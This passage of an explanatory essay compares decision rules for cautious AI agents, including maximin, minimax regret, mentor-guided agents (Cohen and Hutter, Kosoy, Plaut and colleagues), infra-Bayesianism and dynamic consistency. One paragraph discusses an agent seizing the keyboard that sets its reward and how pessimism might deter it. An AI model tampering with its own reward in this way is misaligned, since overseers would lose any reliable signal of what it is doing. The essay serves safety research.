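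When the adviser is available, the minimax regret agent asks, because no mixture of options has a lower maximum regret. It would ask at any price below 0.24, or below 0.4 if it can't randomise. The maximin agent still stays, because asking guarantees only 0.35, which is less than staying guarantees. It would refuse advice at any price above zero and be indifferent if advice were free. Someone who maximised expected value would ask if the chance that the room is safe were between about 8% and 87.5%, so the maximin agent's refusal makes sense only for someone nearly certain that the room is a trap.

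An agent that follows maximin value does ask for information when every uninformed choice is dangerous. If it had to choose between a safe door and a trap, asking would guarantee a value of 0.95, while tossing a coin would guarantee an expected value of only 0.5. The problem arises when the agent has a tolerable default, which is also when designers most want it to consult someone before leaving that default.

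### Agents that try everything

Some theoretical agents learn without help in any environment that a computer could simulate. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that their value approaches the best achievable from their current position in every such environment. Such an agent has to keep trying every course of action indefinitely, because one that has never produced good results might start to.

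Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually either make it happen or lose the ability to. The event could be the agent's own destruction. If the agent loses the ability to destroy itself, they call it incapacitated, since an advanced agent that can't do even that must have lost most of its power to act. The proof assumes that rewards can't stay close to their maximum forever, because an agent receiving such rewards could stop exploring. The result holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

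The theorem is a strong argument against treating long-run optimality as a safety guarantee. An agent in a trap satisfies the definition of long-run optimality because it is doing as well as it can from there. The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control approaches zero. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, but it doesn't require the agent to test every trap itself.

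### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter give a mentor to the agent described earlier, which plans for the worst case over the most probable models that together cover a share β of its belief. This planner needs a separate rule for asking the mentor because, as the door example shows, it would otherwise have no reason to ask.

At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to how probable it considers each one. It then calculates the value of following that mentor model's policy in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

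Suppose the agent at the door thinks the room is equally likely to be safe or a trap, and the mentor equally likely to enter or stay. With β at 0.95, the agent considers both possible rooms, so its worst-case value is 0.4, from staying. One time in four, it draws a safe room and a mentor who enters, a combination worth 1, which is 0.6 more than the worst-case value. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it is below 0.6 three times in ten, so the agent hands over control 7.5% of the time. Its own planner would always stay, but the mentor's possible gains sometimes lead the agent to defer.

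Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2, and the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

The main safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. For any such event, consider a "doom model" that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can count against the doom model without counting equally against the true one. As long as the doom model stays in the agent's set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore prefers another action, or lets the mentor choose if every action has a worst-case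 value of zero. If w is the prior probability of the doom model, then

probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

For a doom model with a prior probability of one in a thousand, a designer who wants 99% assurance needs β to be 0.99999. Rarer doom models require a β even closer to one.

This also resolves the earlier puzzle of the server agent, which waited at a β of 95% but chose Bold again at 99.5%, when the hopeless hypothesis entered its set. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a doom model for every unprecedented event that the theorem covers. If updating every server is unprecedented, a high enough β adds the doom model for Bold to the agent's set. Bold is then worth zero in the worst case, so the agent has no reason to gamble on it.

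The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even know that it would be bad, which is a considerable advantage over any list of forbidden outcomes. But the agent treats unprecedented good events the same way. It would not bring about the first cure for a disease unless the mentor took the decisive step.

Cohen and Hutter also suggest, more informally, that pessimism could stop an agent from tampering with its own reward. Under one model, the reward is whatever number someone types on a certain keyboard, so the agent should seize the keyboard. Under another, the reward reflects how satisfied the operators are, and seizing the keyboard would not satisfy them. An agent that considers both models gives this action a low worst-case value.

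These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The agent's initial models must include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and the mentor must not cause the catastrophe. Nobody could carry out the calculations for a rich set of models, and the performance theorem sets no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

### Catching up with the best policy

Kosoy's delegative learning aims for the best achievable policy instead of the mentor's. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the world and how an adviser behaves in it. It regularly samples one hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. However, it takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the adviser might take that action. Otherwise the adviser acts and the agent watches. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability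 falls below a threshold.

This agent would not enter the room unaided while the trap hypothesis was on its list, because the adviser would never enter a trap. Suppose the adviser enters a safe room 10% of the time and otherwise stays outside. If the agent starts at even odds and drops hypotheses below 1%, it will drop the safe-room hypothesis after seeing the adviser stay outside 44 times. If the adviser enters even once, the agent knows that the room is safe.

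The adviser must never destroy long-term value and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. The agent can then do much better than the adviser, who in this example wastes nine chances in ten. Kosoy proves a bound on regret under each hypothesis, the same kind of guarantee that minimax regret seeks, although the agent also rejects any action that even one hypothesis rules out.

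If the agent's planning horizon grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on its average regret falls to a tenth, while the bound on the number of times it asks rises only tenfold. Longer lists of hypotheses make the bounds much worse, though. Going from 2 to 200 makes the bound on regret at least a thousand times larger, other things being equal. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, so in principle the agent could ask about every one.

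Real agents rarely see exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent either asks its mentor for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough that an agent could learn it in a world without catastrophes.

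In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this exception to agents that must also earn high rewards, in worlds with traps and infinitely many states. Their agent predicts what the mentor would do and follows the prediction only if it has seen the mentor take the same action in a sufficiently similar state. Otherwise, it asks the mentor for help. They assume that an action the mentor chose in one state is about as safe in similar states. Under this assumption, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero over time.

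This may be the first proof that an agent can become self-sufficient in such a world, but the agent may take a very long time to do so. Cutting the bound on how often it asks for help to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps if one number describes each situation, and 10²² times as many if ten numbers do. The actual rate could be much lower than the bound. The agent also needs a measure of similarity that accounts for dangerous differences, which is hard to design if nobody has thought of the danger. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it has no guarantee of improving on a poor mentor.

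### Pessimism about what cannot be learned

All these guarantees except the last require the agent's list of hypotheses to include the true one, which is a dubious requirement when the agent's world contains other agents as complicated as itself. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is meant to avoid this requirement by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy uses the example of an endless sequence of zeros and ones. An agent might suspect that every second digit is zero and have no idea about the others. An ordinary probability distribution must assign probabilities to those other digits too, and they will probably be wrong.

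An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead a set of probability distributions, in this case all those in which every second digit is zero. The agent gives each hypothesis h a prior probability and scores a policy by

Σ prior(h) · [lowest expected reward over the distributions in h]

A maximin agent learns which hypotheses hold and plans for the worst only within each one. Kosoy therefore defends maximin value on the grounds that the agent is pessimistic only about what it can't learn. For instance, this answers Harsanyi's complaint that maximin tells people not to fly because the plane might crash, since the agent can learn a hypothesis that limits how often planes crash.

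The agent's caution depends on whether the designer treats the possibilities as separate hypotheses or groups them into one. In the original server example, suppose the benign and hazardous possibilities are separate hypotheses with prior probabilities of 90% and 10%. The scores are then 0 for Wait, 5.2 for Modest and 8 for Bold, so the agent chooses Bold. If both possibilities belong to one hypothesis, the agent waits. At the door, the agent can't learn what is in the room without entering or asking, which suggests grouping the possibilities into one hypothesis, in which case a maximin agent stays forever.

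Kosoy objects that minimax expected regret doesn't work well with learning. Its nearest equivalent is the adversarial bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards may change arbitrarily, and compares its total reward with that of the best single option in hindsight. This works for simple choices, but an agent would need far too much data in Markov decision processes. The comparison also assumes that the rewards would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently, which is false if an opponent reacts to its choices.

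This is a good objection to using regret when the world keeps changing in unknown ways. It is much weaker when the agent has a list of fixed hypotheses, since Kosoy's own delegative agent has a regret bound in that case.

Kosoy has also asked which decision rules allow an agent to learn. Suppose a rule scores the set of results that a policy could produce. A list of hypotheses is learnable under that rule if one way of acting comes arbitrarily close to the best score under each hypothesis as the agent becomes more patient. Maximin value and Hurwicz's mixture of best and worst cases both allow learning in a natural class of environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other. Rules that never penalise extra uncertainty also allow learning, but they amount to assuming that the environment favours the agent. Adding together the worst cases for two different reward functions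 generally does not allow learning.

Whether any other rules pass is an open question. If none do, this would be a new kind of argument for maximin value, based on learning instead of axioms about preferences. It would probably not count against minimax regret, because Kosoy's question covers only rules that depend on a policy's own results, and regret also depends on what other policies would have achieved. The environments that pass the test also have no traps.

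Infra-Bayesian learning still measures performance by regret. The agent has learned a hypothesis when its guaranteed reward is close to the highest guarantee that the hypothesis allows. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds on this regret for repeated choices. The theory therefore uses maximin value to define the optimum within each hypothesis, and requires regret relative to that optimum to be small across hypotheses.

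### A first working version

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a small infra-Bayesian agent on simple repeated choices. In one test, lever 1 paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change these probabilities at every step. The agent always pulled lever 2, which guaranteed at least a 0.4 chance of a payout, and would have continued even if lever 1 had paid more every time.

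Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because the process might be luring the agent towards lever 1. But the test gives little reason to prefer maximin value. The largest regret per pull is 0.5 for lever 1 and 0.3 for lever 2, so a minimax regret agent that can't randomise would also choose lever 2. A Bayesian agent with equal weights would too, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

A second test included catastrophes. One lever paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent had to learn which was which. In risky worlds, pulling the better lever also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which lever was better, but took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. The table compares this agent with a Bayesian agent that always chose the lever with the higher expected reward.

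| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Maximin value protected the agent from a badly wrong prior, but it did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Its regret was high in mostly safe worlds. Pulling the worse lever in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent typically pulled it 99 times.

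Minimax regret would have led to much the same choices once the agent knew which lever was which. Over 100 pulls, avoiding the better lever forgoes a gain of 40 in a safe world, while pulling it has an expected loss of 960 in a risky one. The agent is cautious mostly because the possible catastrophe is so large, and it would be cautious under either rule.

Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, so it can't yet plan to avoid a trap. They also note that their regret bounds grow in proportion to time, so they haven't shown that its average regret shrinks to zero.

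### When new evidence changes the plan

An agent that maximises expected value under a single probability distribution can make a plan, observe something and still want to carry out the plan. Halpern and Leung cite a proof by Epstein and Le Breton that under nearly every other kind of rule, an agent will sometimes want to abandon its plan after observing something.

Suppose the server agent makes its plan before a coin toss. On heads, the agent can't install the update, and an insurer pays the company 10 if the undocumented program exists. On tails, the insurer pays nothing and the agent chooses between Wait, Modest and Bold.

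| Choice after tails | Plan's value if benign | Plan's value if hazardous | Plan's lowest value | Lowest value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 3 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Bold | 5 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Before the toss, a maximin agent that doesn't randomise plans to choose Modest, because the possible insurance payment makes up for the possible loss. Once the coin has landed tails, the payment is no longer possible and the agent waits instead, even though the toss revealed nothing about the program. A minimax regret agent chooses Modest both before and after the toss, because the payment doesn't affect its regrets.

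Minimax regret can also lead an agent to abandon a plan when an option expires. Suppose the menu includes Gamble, which the agent would have to start by ten o'clock, and it would have to start everything else at midnight. In the evening, an agent that can't randomise plans to choose Bold, as it did when Gamble was first added to the menu. By midnight Gamble is no longer available, so the agent switches to Modest. It could stick to its plan by continuing to count Gamble as a missed opportunity. Halpern and Leung think either approach could be justified.

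An agent that updates each hypothesis separately can also learn too little from evidence, because it rules out only the hypotheses that the evidence makes impossible. After hearing that the first 990 of 1,000 cupcakes were intact, Halpern and Leung's delivery robot would still take the hypothesis that ten are broken as seriously as the hypothesis that one is. This is one reason they proposed a weighted version of regret.

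An agent can instead choose a rule for using data before it sees any, picking the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Lim and Park show that the agent may not want to follow this rule once it has the data. In their example, 550 of 1,000 patients recover on treatment A and 99 of 100 on treatment B. Under the minimax regret rule, each treatment's score is its number of recoveries minus half the number of patients who received it, and the higher score wins. A scores 50 and B scores 49, so everyone gets A under the rule, although 55% recovered on A and 99% on B.

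The rule is designed for the worst case, in which the two success rates differ by only about 2.3 percentage points. It doesn't change even when the data almost rule out such a small difference, as they do here. The example is artificial, because the trial is supposed to assign patients by tossing a fair coin, which would practically never produce groups of 1,000 and 100. But in Lim and Park's simulations with 1,000 patients, the rule also sometimes rejected a treatment that a standard statistical test favoured, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

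Lim and Park's remedy is to decide in advance which hypotheses the agent will take seriously after each possible observation, such as those within a confidence interval. The agent finds the worst case for each observation, then averages these over the observations, so it needs probabilities for the observations but not for the hypotheses. This works with either rule. In the coin example, the maximin agent plans from the start to wait after tails, and it follows that plan when tails comes up.

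Infra-Bayesian updating instead makes the agent consistent by preserving the original plan. Each distribution carries a constant that records what the agent would have received if events had gone differently. After tails, the constant is 5 (half of the insurer's 10) if the program exists and 0 if it doesn't. The agent adds this to half of each option's value, which reproduces the plan's values in the table, so it still chooses Modest. It accepts a possible loss of 2 because of a payment it can no longer receive. A designer who wants the agent to limit losses in its actual situation would probably prefer Lim and Park's version, while one who cares about the guarantee made before the toss has a reason to keep the constant.
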